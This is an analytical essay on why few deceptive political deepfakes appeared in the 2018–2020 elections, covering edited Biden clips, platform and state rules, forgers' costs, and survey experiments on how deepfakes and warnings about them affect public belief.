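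Others looking for deepfakes that autumn counted differently. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and the 2020 United States election*, an October post on the security company's blog, found "just one", and it was not the Biden clip. Phil Ehr, a Democrat running for Congress, had released an advertisement with a fake video of his opponent, Matt Gaetz, having a political change of heart. It told viewers to imagine what Vladimir Putin could be doing with the same tools. Malwarebytes objected that many people never watch a video to the end and so might miss the disclosure. Some viewers of the Belgian video had missed its disclosure in this way.

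A deepfake of Putin also appeared in one of two advertisements from RepresentUs, a nonpartisan advocacy group. The other used a deepfake of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. In each, the leader tells Americans that he doesn't need to interfere with their election because they are damaging their democracy without help. RepresentUs released the advertisements openly as deepfakes. Meneses thinks they were perhaps the first serious use of deepfakes in an American political campaign, but gives no figures for their audience or effect. Two days before the vote, VentureBeat's *Deepfakes may not have upended the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) described the role of AI-made videos as "little more than a cameo".

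#### The edited clips

Ordinary editing produced some of the scenes that people had expected from deepfakes. In December 2019, a newspaper article that Meneses quotes asked readers to imagine a video in which the Democratic nominee endorses Trump. In March 2020, Trump retweeted a clip that seemed to show Biden, then still competing for the nomination, more or less endorsing him. PolitiFact's Sherman consulted C-SPAN's recording and reported that the clip was real footage of a speech with the end of the remark missing. Dan Scavino, the White House's social media director, had also shared it, and his post was the first to receive Twitter's new "manipulated media" label.

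*Thirty-Six Hours of Cheapfakes* (Jurecic and Schulz, 2020) covers three more misleading clips of Biden that Republican officials posted within about 36 hours at the end of August. In the simplest, a three-second clip from the Trump campaign's account @TrumpWarRoom, Biden says, "You won't be safe in Joe Biden's America." In the full sentence, he is quoting Trump and his running mate.

The video Scavino posted showed Biden apparently asleep and snoring during a live television interview. *Does This Video Show Joe Biden Sleeping During A Local TV Interview* (Atienza, 2020) traced its parts to a 2011 interview with the singer Harry Belafonte and an online town hall in which Biden had briefly looked down. Its creator, who was apparently based in Denmark, told BuzzFeed News that he had meant it as a parody and that his original included a disclaimer, which Scavino's copy lacked. Scavino's copy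 drew more than two million views on Twitter, the number that the "yes" camp in the 2018 wager had needed. Twitter labelled it as manipulated, but it came down only after a copyright complaint.

The third clip, from Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, was the most intricate. Ady Barkan, an activist with the nerve disease ALS, spoke through a device that turned his eye movements into an artificial voice. He had interviewed Biden about police reform in July. In Scalise's version, Barkan appears to ask whether "we can redirect some of the funding for police", and Biden says yes, but Barkan's question had not included the words "for police".

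Barkan suspected that Scalise's staff had found his voice generator and typed in the extra words, which would have made the clip something close to a voice clone. McCarthy (2020), in PolitiFact's *House Republican's video manipulates activist's computerized voice to attack Biden*, compared the clip with the full interview and showed that the editor had instead spliced in words from an earlier question of Barkan's. As Jurecic and Schulz pointed out, Barkan's lips don't move when he speaks, so viewers couldn't see that the sound and picture didn't match. To do the same with almost anyone else, the editor would have needed the lip-sync software that people were worried about.

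Scalise deleted the post and said the clip "shouldn't have been edited", but insisted that it fairly represented Biden's position. He was partly right, because Biden agrees in the full interview that some police money could go elsewhere. But Biden also says this is different from defunding the police, and the edit removed that distinction.

Twitter labelled all three clips, but only after journalists or, in one case, Barkan had pointed out the changes. Soon afterwards, The Washington Post published Hwang and Watts's *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare* (2020). Hwang and Watts opened with Scalise's and Scavino's cheapfakes as examples, and acknowledged that deepfakes were not playing a major role so far.

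#### Invented people and false claims of fraud

Machine learning did help some deceivers in 2020 by generating portraits of people who did not exist. A 64-page dossier on the supposed business links of Biden's son Hunter with China was attributed to Martin Aspen, of a firm called Typhoon Investigations. According to an account that Meneses cites, journalists found that Aspen did not exist and that his photograph was AI-generated. That summer, a Russian operation had also used computer-generated portraits for the invented editors of its website, Peace Data.

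These portraits show people who don't exist, so they aren't deepfakes. A fake video of a candidate would be false evidence, while a fake portrait makes the source of a false story look like a real person. An online search for the portrait won't find an original photograph.

The false claim with the greatest consequences in these elections did not depend on deepfakes. After losing on 3 November 2020, Trump said that widespread fraud had cost him the election, although the committees that coordinate election security called the vote "the most secure in American history". The claim often spread as plain text and speech, and sometimes through genuine video with a false description. In December, Trump's lawyers showed Georgia legislators security footage from a counting centre in Atlanta and said it showed election workers with smuggled ballots. State investigators watched the whole recording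 and saw ordinary counting. The claim of a stolen election brought a crowd to the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Twitter labelled 300,000 tweets as misleading between 27 October and mid-November, about 0.2% of all posts about the election. The company's summary, in a news report that Meneses quotes, did not mention deepfakes. A viral video supposedly showed Biden wearing a hidden wire during a debate, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained that the wire was a crease in his shirt.

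### What could have gone unseen

Nobody measured how any of these items affected votes. The closest evidence comes from two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020, reported in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the first, researchers showed people an imitation Facebook feed that could include an invented scandal about a Democratic candidate, presented as a deepfake video or in another form such as audio, text or a skit. The video deceived people no more than the other forms did. This is good evidence about a single exposure in a survey, and it makes an extraordinary effect from an unnoticed deepfake less likely, but it doesn't show how many deepfakes went unnoticed.

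How much we can conclude from finding so few deepfakes depends on how likely people were to notice one, and fact-checkers are less likely to catch a fake in a private group than on a public page. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a deceptive deepfake in a certain campaign. If fact-checkers would catch 95% of such fakes on public pages, finding none there should lower the estimate to about 5%. If they would catch only 20% of those in private groups, finding none there should lower it only to about 44%.

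In the presidential race, someone would almost certainly have noticed a convincing fake of Biden or Trump with millions of public views. Reporters, rival campaigns and platforms were all looking for one, and they found a three-second cheapfake within a day or so. So we can be confident that there was no viral fake of a presidential candidate, the scenario politicians had described most often.

The evidence is much weaker for private messages, as the Delhi election shows. The Tiwari videos went to thousands of WhatsApp groups, and a few members remarked on an odd movement of the mouth. But the public learned that the videos were fake only after the vote, when their makers talked about them. When VICE sent the videos to AltNews, an Indian fact-checking site, its staff couldn't establish that they were fake. ThePrint's reporters also found a deepfake of Kejriwal speaking Punjabi while researching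 the story. In Britain, Galvin said his team had struggled to follow campaigners who organised in WhatsApp, Telegram and closed Facebook groups.

Local races had fewer reporters than national ones. David Doermann, a witness at the 2019 House hearing, told NPR that fakes could do substantial damage in local races, whereas people would quickly debunk a fake of a national candidate. He was judging vulnerability and cited no example. Meneses also cited no example in suggesting that platforms' filters very likely stopped several political deepfakes before the public saw them. That is possible, but given the poor results in Facebook's contest, some would probably have slipped through.

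### The predictions against the outcomes

The scorecard covers the four elections and includes the Belgian, Italian and other cases only where they bear on a prediction. "Did not happen" means no such event is known, and it would very probably have come to light if it had occurred.

| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive deepfake video of a candidate | Partly happened | The Tiwari videos had no label and misled voters about who was speaking, but his own party circulated them. No hostile deepfake that passed as real came to light in the American or British votes. |
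| A state-backed fake | Partly happened | A Russian operation used AI-made portraits for invented editors. No known state-backed deepfake showed a candidate. |
| A deepfake decides a national or city-wide result | Did not happen | No deceptive deepfake with a large audience appeared in the American or British votes, and the party that used one in Delhi lost heavily. |
| A deepfake decides a single seat or local race | Cannot be known | Few people were checking local races or private groups, and nobody measured effects on voters. |
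| People dismiss real recordings as fake | Partly happened | Opponents of Gabon's president did so with his New Year address, outside these four elections. How much anyone gained from such doubts is unknown. |
| Cheapfakes spread widely | Happened | Scavino's clip of Biden passed two million views, and the edited Starmer interview was shared thousands of times. |

Deepfakes' effect on trust in real recordings is the hardest to measure. Shortly before the 2020 vote, CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* reported that experts considered a disruptive deepfake of a candidate unlikely and worried more about the mere existence of the technology. Reporters can count the times politicians publicly call a recording fake, but a voter who privately dismisses a genuine video because anything might be fake leaves no record.

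## Why did the predicted election deepfakes not appear by 2020?

People made deepfakes of politicians in the years up to 2020, but no hostile one that passed as real came to light in the American or British votes. João Paulo Meneses, who studied the US election, argues that the warnings worked, because the number and variety of the fears created the conditions that kept malicious deepfakes out of the vote. Tim Hwang and Hany Farid argued that propagandists had easier ways to lie. Others thought the software wasn't good enough yet. More than one of these explanations could be right.

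### Meneses's four factors

Meneses lists four factors: social networks took a more active role, states passed laws, AI tools remained hard to obtain and use, and the public became more alert. If he is right, the predictions of disaster were self-defeating forecasts, meaning they led people to prevent what was predicted. But the difficulty of the tools had little to do with the warnings. Good fakes were hard to make mainly because the technology was new, although a few researchers did hold back, such as Siwei Lyu, whose group never published its code.

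Texas was the first to act, making it a crime from 1 September 2019 to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) defines such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" in which a real person appears to do something that never happened. The definition doesn't mention AI, so on its face it could also cover some cheapfakes. According to an analysis of the bill for the Texas Legislature (2019), the offence is a Class A misdemeanour, which in Texas can mean up to a year in jail.

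The governor signed the California Legislature's *AB 730* (2019) on 3 October. It banned people from distributing, with "actual malice", deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election. In law, actual malice means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists exemptions for satire, parody and news sites that clearly state that the recording is inaccurate. The ban would have lapsed on 1 January 2023, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) amended it the previous September.

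Only about a fifth of Americans lived in California and Texas, and a forger in Moscow or Tehran had little to fear from a Texas prosecutor. The two states' laws also applied only for a limited time before an election. According to The Washington Post, Dan Scavino of the White House and Representative Steve Scalise posted their edited clips of Joe Biden on 30 August 2020. That was 65 days before the vote, too early for even California's longer window.

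On 6 January 2020, Facebook announced a rule on manipulated media. It would remove videos that were made with AI and would probably mislead viewers into thinking someone had said words they never said (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media*, 2020). The rule exempted satire and videos edited only to cut words or change their order. Nieman Lab (2020) noted that Facebook would apparently still allow the slowed-down Pelosi clip. Facebook confirmed to Reuters that the clip didn't meet the criteria for removal, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube details how it will tackle misleading election content*.

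In February, YouTube (2020) set out a policy on doctored videos that mislead viewers and could cause "egregious harm", such as a clip that makes a government official appear to be dead. The policy didn't cover real clips merely taken out of context. Twitter announced a broader rule on 4 February and began labelling posts on 5 March. Roth and Achuthan, two Twitter managers, wrote that staff would consider whether the material had been significantly altered or fabricated, whether the poster was sharing it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Their criteria included changes to timing and framing, so the rule also applied to cheapfakes. Twitter would remove a post only if it threatened people's safety, rights or privacy. According to Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020), this was unlikely to satisfy critics such as Biden and Pelosi.

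Rules against deepfakes would have missed some of the scenes that people feared most. Chesney and Citron had imagined a fake audio clip on the eve of an election that seems to reveal a candidate's crimes, but Facebook's deepfake rule and the Texas law both applied only to video. Rubio and Schiff had imagined a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. Facebook's rule concerned invented words, so it would not have covered a silent video of the bribe, although the company could still have limited the video's spread once a fact-checker had rated it false.

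Public awareness is harder to measure. Paul Barrett of New York University, who had put deepfakes first among his disinformation predictions for 2020, said after the vote that the warnings might have convinced would-be forgers that people would quickly expose their clips as fake. The reply to Giles and Hwang that Stanford CIS posted argues, by contrast, that video is unusually persuasive, that people more readily believe a fake that suits their views, and that even those who have heard a lot about deepfakes can be shocked by one, as the case of Rana Ayyub suggests.

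Meneses needs to show that the warnings produced these measures and that the measures kept deepfakes out. There is good evidence that the warnings produced the measures. Schiff urged the companies in June 2019 to write policies, and Facebook did so within seven months. Twitter gathered more than 6,500 responses to its draft, and over 70% of the users who responded said that doing nothing about misleading altered media would be unacceptable. To show that the measures kept deepfakes out, we would want to find forgers who gave up because of them.

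### What a deepfake cost a propagandist

A month before the vote, Farid told NPR that a deepfake was like a bazooka and a spliced video like a slingshot, and that "it turns out the slingshot works". Hwang had worked out the costs of deepfakes in two papers that year. In *Deepfakes – Primer and Forecast* (2020), written in May for a NATO research centre, he concluded that the benefit of deepfakes to a disinformation campaign did not yet outweigh the cost.

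A forger needed data, which is much easier to find for a president than for someone who rarely appears on film. The candidates whom fact-checkers watched least also tended to have the least footage, which complicates the worry about local races. The forger also needed specialised processors, which cost several thousand dollars each. One team used eight of them to produce state-of-the-art results. The software was largely free but took skill to use.

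In a July threat assessment for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang adds that deepfake makers need time to train a model and need to avoid having the fake traced to them. A campaign that wants to exploit Tuesday's debate can cut a misleading clip that night, but a custom model may not be ready until people have lost interest. Few people can build a custom model compared with the thousands who can slow down a video, so a sophisticated fake narrows the list of suspects.

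A forger could avoid some of these costs by using a popular app, but Hwang pointed out that an app with many users leaves many examples online, which researchers can use to train detectors. Fakes from a custom model are harder to detect but cost more to make, and a well-funded group might hold its fake back until a crucial moment.

Cheap face swaps were on sale by 2019, but convincing fakes took much more work. The Tom Cruise videos that spread on TikTok in early 2021 required many hours of footage of the actor, two months of model training and two processors that cost more than $5,795 each.

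A small calculation shows when the extra expense makes sense. The attacker's expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = (\text{chance it works} \times \text{prize}) - \text{cost of making it} - (\text{chance of being traced} \times \text{loss if traced})$$

All the figures in the table are illustrative, and none comes from a real campaign.

| | Cheapfake | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it works | 10% | 12% |
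| Prize if it works | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of making it | $100 | $10,000 |
| Chance of being traced | 2% | 5% |
| Loss if traced | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected gain | $8,900 | −$500 |

The cheapfake has a much higher expected gain here because the deepfake costs so much to make. If that cost fell to $100, the deepfake's expected gain would be $9,400, slightly more than the cheapfake's. But a government that wants to swing a presidential election might value success at $10 million. The deepfake would then be worth $1,187,500 and the cheapfake $998,900. The $10,000 cost of making the deepfake would hardly matter, and the result would depend on its two extra percentage points of success. If both fakes worked 10% of the time, the deepfake would be worth $11,400 less, however much the government valued success.

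Cost can explain why a hobbyist or a small campaign didn't make deepfakes, but a rich state's choice depends on how much the added realism helps. In the survey experiments of autumn 2020, a deepfake deceived people no more than other fakes did. If that holds outside surveys, the extra chance of success was close to zero, and even a rich attacker had little reason to choose a deepfake. The risk of being traced can also reverse the result. If exposure would cost the government $10 million as well, the cheapfake is again the better choice, by $109,900.

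### The deepfakes that China and Iran held back

CNN (2024) reported that operatives working for the Chinese and Iranian governments made deepfake audio or video as part of a campaign to influence American voters in the closing weeks of the 2020 election, but never released it. Current and former US officials described the intelligence, which the National Security Agency had collected. They didn't know what the fakes depicted or why the operatives held them back.

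This is the most direct evidence about motive, and it counts against the idea that nobody was interested. It also weakens the simplest version of the cost argument, because operatives with a finished deepfake have already paid to make it. Only doubts about whether it will work and fear of the consequences could still stop them from using it. A former senior official mentioned both to CNN, saying "The technology has to be good; I don't think it was that good," and adding that China lacked the appetite for risk, while Iran probably had it.

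Iran's behaviour fits that judgement. According to US prosecutors, Iranian operatives tried to influence voters that year by posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and spreading a video that purported to show a voter registration database being hacked. They took risks with an ordinary deception but didn't use their deepfakes. Someone familiar with the intelligence thought the Iranians either lacked faith in the technology or had no clear orders. None of the people CNN quoted mentioned platform rules, state laws or wary voters as a reason, though a more alert public would have raised the standard that a fake had to meet. CNN's story relies largely on anonymous officials speaking almost four years later, but it supports the view that the technology was still immature, at least for Iran.

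The tools were clumsy. Matt Turek, who led the Pentagon research agency's work on detection, told NPR that nobody could download an app, type in a script and get a video of a politician saying it, though he thought that might change within a few years. Yet skilled people could already make good fakes, as BuzzFeed and RepresentUs had shown. Those clips were openly fake, so they were easier to make than the convincing fake Iran would have needed.

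### Elections before the rules

Elections held before the laws and platform rules offer a simple test of Meneses's claim about them. In the US midterms of November 2018, ten months before the Texas law and 14 months before Facebook's rule, no deepfake of a candidate reached a large audience. Britain voted 25 days before Facebook announced its rule, and the deepfakes of its party leaders were made to warn people about the technology.

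Deepfakes were therefore scarce before most of the measures that Meneses credits, which favours Hwang's explanation or the early state of the technology. Meneses could still be partly right, because tools improved between 2018 and 2020 and the rules might have held back a growing threat. The public had also already heard plenty of warnings by the midterms.

The Delhi case supports his argument less than it first seems to. The one deceptive deepfake of a candidate did appear on WhatsApp, where encryption kept the platform from seeing what people sent. But Manoj Tiwari's own party, the BJP, made the videos so that he would seem to speak Haryanvi. An editor can cut words out of a real speech but can't easily make a man's lips match a dialect he isn't speaking. The BJP used a deepfake for something a cheapfake did badly, as Hwang's reasoning about costs and benefits would lead us to expect.

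South Korea is the closest comparison among other countries. Malwarebytes cited figures from Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, in which South Koreans made up 9.1% of targets, behind only Americans and Britons. Its writer had seen very few deepfakes of South Korean politicians, if any, because most of the fakes were pornography depicting pop singers. Overall, 4.5% of targets were in politics and 63.9% in entertainment. South Korea elected a parliament in April 2020, so a lack of tools or local targets can't fully explain the scarcity of political deepfakes. But Facebook's and Twitter's new rules also applied there, so this comparison can't isolate their effect.

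### Cheapfakes under the rules

If platform rules deterred deepfakes, they should also have deterred the other fakes they covered. This can't be tested on Facebook, because its rule allowed ordinary edits. A propagandist who wanted to comply would have switched from deepfakes to cheapfakes, so the spread of cheapfakes on Facebook fits Meneses's account as well as Hwang's.

Twitter's rule covered both deepfakes and cruder fakes. Scavino received the platform's first "manipulated media" label in March 2020, but it evidently didn't deter him, as he posted the video of a sleeping Biden less than six months later. Hwang and Clint Watts suggested in the Washington Post that crude fakes suited such people because the fakes are often obvious enough to pass off as satire or jokes. People sharing a realistic deepfake would not have had that excuse.

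This evidence supports Farid's slingshot argument, but it comes from powerful people whom Twitter was reluctant to punish. Anonymous users, whom the company could suspend more readily, might have been more cautious.

### After the tools became cheap

In May 2020, Hwang found it surprising that propagandists hadn't used deepfakes more. If immature technology was the main obstacle, political deepfakes should have become common and effective once anyone could make them.

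Russia's invasion of Ukraine was an early test of deepfakes, because the stakes were high and the Russian state had money. In February 2022, days before the invasion, Russia apparently sent a car carrying corpses over a bomb and blamed Ukraine, according to a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis. It took a week to disprove the story. A deepfake of President Zelensky that circulated in March was so crude that people debunked it within minutes. The essay concludes that deepfakes were not worth the trouble, though one poor fake doesn't show what a good one could do.

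By the 2024 elections, cost was a much weaker explanation. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case that year in which a deepfake video decisively altered a result, and noted that the most plausible exceptions in recent elections involved audio. That is a demanding test, and few investigations could show whether a deepfake had met it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged that half of the AI content they examined was not deceptive. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, quotes their finding that the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI. The limits of early technology help explain why few deepfakes appeared in 2018 and 2020, especially ones using cloned voices, but they can't be the only reason fake videos of candidates stayed marginal.

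It is harder to tell from later elections whether Hwang's or Meneses's explanation is right, because the warnings multiplied too. The R Street Institute makes a similar argument to Meneses's about the 2024 presidential election, saying that tens of thousands of news articles, public service announcements and a February 2024 agreement among technology companies largely eliminated surprise.

Warnings alone don't explain why election deepfakes stayed rare while other uses grew. People also warned about sexual deepfakes and voice-clone fraud, and Reddit had banned its deepfake pornography forum in 2018, yet Raza found that both harms grew. The difference is that these uses needed deepfakes more. A fraudster has to sound like a particular relative or boss, and the pornography depends on a particular woman's face, but a political lie can often work without imitating anyone. Lee Foster, an expert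 on influence operations, told CNN that propagandists had rarely struggled to create content and that their difficulty was getting it in front of enough people, which AI had not solved. The comparison is imperfect because reporters and politicians gave far more attention to election fakes than to the others.

Testimony from people who changed their plans would best support Meneses's explanation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI propaganda in India and Taiwan, found some such testimony from Indian creators, who often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. Rules and public suspicion can therefore affect what political deepfakes look like. But these creators still made them, and the study came five years after the election Meneses was explaining.

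Meneses can't show that the warnings and rules prevented the predicted deepfakes in the United States, because he has no comparison, though he is careful not to assume that they would work elsewhere. He would need a similar election in which people had the same tools but had not heard the warnings or faced the rules. Such an election would be hard to find, because by 2020 news of deepfakes had spread about as widely as the software.

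## Did the coverage change what people believe AI can do?

The claim that warnings kept deepfakes out of the 2020 election depends on people having heard the warnings and believed them. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson assume something similar when they argue that reporters' speculation about the future affects what the public expects. They may be right, but they studied news stories, not the people who read them.

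To show that the coverage changed people's beliefs, a researcher would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, and specify which belief changed. People can hold separate beliefs about whether deepfakes exist, how convincing they are, how common they are, and whether they could spot one themselves, and each can change without the others. In the summer of 2019, an informed person would have said that deepfakes existed, that the best were convincing but most were not, and that deepfakes of politicians were rare. News stories could have taught people that the technology existed while misleading them about how often anyone used it.

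### What people told pollsters

The most quoted survey figure comes from Pew Research Center's *About three-quarters of Americans favor steps to restrict altered videos and images* (2019). Pew surveyed 6,127 US adults (Next TV, *Pew*, 2019) between 19 February and 4 March 2019. Of those surveyed, 63% said "made-up or altered videos and images" caused a great deal of confusion about the facts of current events, and another 27% said they caused some.

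Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson cite the 63% as a sign that the public shares the fear of deepfakes, but the question was much wider, and a respondent could have had an ordinary doctored photograph in mind. People were worried before deepfakes existed. Just after the 2016 election, 64% of US adults said fake news stories caused a great deal of confusion (Pew Research Center and Elon University, 2017). The two questions differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but they give no sign that deepfakes had made people more worried by early 2019. The 2019 interviews took place before the Pelosi video and the House hearing, so they missed the busiest weeks of coverage.

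Pew's published figures don't show how many people had heard of deepfakes, but Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) asked about this in *The Liar's Dividend*, their experiments on politicians who call true stories fake. The share of respondents who had not heard of algorithms that produce fake video fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. The researchers recruited the two groups through different survey companies, so some of the drop may reflect who signs up with each.

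| Belief | Closest survey answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes exist | 22% had not heard of the technology in 2021, and 8% in 2022 | 2,503 and 4,432 US adults (*The Liar's Dividend*) |
| They are convincing | 61% said it was too much to ask the average American to recognise altered videos and images | 6,127 US adults, 2019 (Pew Research Center) |
| I could spot one | 53% said they found altered content easy to recognise | The same survey |
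| They are common | 66% said they at least sometimes came across altered videos and images meant to mislead | The same survey |

The 66% can't mostly have been talking about deepfakes. Deeptrace found fewer than 15,000 deepfake videos online that summer, nearly all of them pornographic. People may have been thinking of edited clips and photographs, or of real footage they took for fake. The 53% is also hard to interpret, because someone who fails to notice an altered video won't know they missed it.

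Recent polls measure different things. In a Marist University survey of 2 to 4 March 2026, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about that year's midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Someone could expect this harm while thinking that most fakes were crude. The answers may also reflect a general dislike of AI. In a Siena University and New York Times poll that May, 35% of registered voters called AI mostly bad and 16% mostly good.

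In these surveys, many people were worried, and most Americans in the samples had heard of deepfakes by 2021. But none of the pollsters asked the same question before and after deepfakes appeared, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of this came from the news.

### What watching a deepfake does

Chadwick and his colleague Cristian Vaccari tested BuzzFeed's fake Obama video on a representative sample of 2,005 British people. Two groups each saw a short clip, of either 4 or 26 seconds, that contained the insult to Trump but ended before Jordan Peele appeared. A third group saw the whole video, including the part that reveals the trick. The researchers then asked everyone whether Barack Obama had ever called Donald Trump a "dipshit".

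| Version | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The clips left more people unsure than the full video did, but they didn't fool more people. Oddly, a sixth of those who saw Peele explain the trick still answered "yes". Some may have been thinking of what Obama might have said in private, since the question included the word "ever".

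The researchers also looked at trust. People who answered "I don't know" trusted news on social media less afterwards, by 0.175 of a point on a four-point scale. The short clips raised the share of unsure people by about 8.5 percentage points, so the effect of the clips on trust, through uncertainty, was

$$0.085 \times 0.175 \approx 0.015$$

of a point, which is tiny. It also depends on a weaker kind of evidence than the rest of the experiment. Vaccari and Chadwick decided at random who saw which video, but nobody decided at random who would feel unsure, and the unsure people may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

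Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* presents the study to general readers. The article explains that the experiment measured trust in news on social media, but anyone who read only the title would think the finding was much broader.

Deepfakes convince many people, but in one study they convinced about as many as fake audio or text did. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) describes experiments from autumn 2020 that used an imitation Facebook feed and an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for a fake audio recording and 42% for written text, according to Washington University in St. Louis. A news story would have been right to say that deepfakes could fool people, but this evidence would not have supported a claim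 that they were uniquely able to do so.

Later experiments had mostly similar results. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers in Ireland had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with free or easily available online tools, then tested the videos on 443 people. The videos planted false memories and made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians shown. But Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that they did not consistently work better than the same false story in plain text. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), an analysis of real posts, found AI-made misinformation slightly less believable than conventional misinformation.

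Utah Valley University (2026) reported, more alarmingly, that deepfakes changed voters' opinions as effectively as real videos and that viewers could not reliably tell which they had seen. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, the team asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, then showed each person one of four videos, two real and two fake. With so few people per video, the team could easily have missed a modest difference between real and fake. The result also fits the other experiments fairly well. If plain text can mislead as many people as a deepfake does, it isn't surprising that a fake speaker making an argument persuades about as well as a real one.

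These effects may not last. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes harmed the reputations of the politicians they showed, but the damage mostly faded within a week. Seeing a video twice made American viewers think worse of the politician but did not make them more likely to believe the claim.

This evidence all comes from people who watched a deepfake, and few people may have watched one in the early years. The Obama video had nearly 15 million views on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, yet only 4.1% of Chadwick and Vaccari's participants said they had seen it before. Far more people probably heard about deepfakes than watched one, so the effects of warnings are better evidence of journalism's influence.

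### What a warning does

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, first checked how alarming the coverage was. In March 2021 they searched the five most popular US news websites and found 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". They acknowledge that this method picks up some irrelevant articles, but the result agrees with other scholars' closer readings of the coverage.

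They then ran two online experiments in 2020. Some participants saw a warning directly above a video. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that a computer could now "convincingly manipulate videos of people", but it did not say that the video was fake.

In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. They then rated how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that a computer had faked the video. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73. If it had helped people spot fakes, it would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more than suspicion of the real video.

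The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promises to protect a woman's right to an abortion. All 1,925 people in the analysis knew his party, so the promise could have surprised them. The warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points.

| Video | Warning | Agreed it was a deepfake | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician | No | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
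| Deepfake of the invented politician | Yes | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Real clip of Romney | No | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Real clip of Romney | Yes | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

The warning also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share of people who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, although they had just watched him do so.

This is the best evidence that alarming messages change beliefs, because the researchers chose at random who saw the warning. But they put the warning right above the video and asked about the video straight away, whereas a newspaper reader might see a suspicious clip weeks after reading about deepfakes. Ternovski and his colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say researchers still need to test real news articles. They also point out that real readers may see many warnings, which could make the effect larger.

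It is also hard to judge the coverage of 2018 to 2020 from the experiment because most participants had probably already heard of deepfakes. Even without a warning, about a quarter of them thought the real Romney clip was a deepfake, perhaps because what he said surprised them or because they had already read plenty of news about deepfakes. Only 22% of the people surveyed for *The Liar's Dividend* in February 2021 had not heard of the technology, so for most participants Ternovski's experiments probably measure the effect of one more warning.

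Other kinds of message seem to work better. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both improved how well people spotted political deepfakes. Barari and his colleagues found that people with more digital literacy were better at telling real clips from fake ones, though those people also differ from others in many ways that could explain the result. These findings are consistent with Ternovski's, since teaching people what to look for is different from telling them to be afraid. News stories in 2018 and 2019 did some of both, and their advice could go out of date, as the tip about blinking did.

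#### A newspaper tests its readers

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. In one, readers tried to pick out the AI-generated pictures from three pairs. In the other, they saw similar pictures and tried to say where the photographer had taken them. Readers got only 28% of the AI questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

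The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by only 0.05 standard deviations. The abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* gave an earlier figure of 0.1 for that fall, which is still only about a third of the rise in concern.

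Readers who took the AI quiz also visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more over the next three days than the other group, and after five months they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. This fits Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's suspicion that stories about fakery help journalists defend their standing. It also gives newspapers a commercial reason to run such stories, whether or not the danger is large. One of the researchers works for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Nearly all the readers were already subscribers, so people who don't trust newspapers might react differently.

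The rise in concern may have been temporary. A follow-up in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern. The quiz may have lost its effect, or everybody may have become equally worried by then.

The survey question is a flawed measure of beliefs about AI. It told respondents that it was now "easy and deceptively realistic to create and spread disinformation" and asked how problematic they found this, but they couldn't say whether they thought the statement was true.

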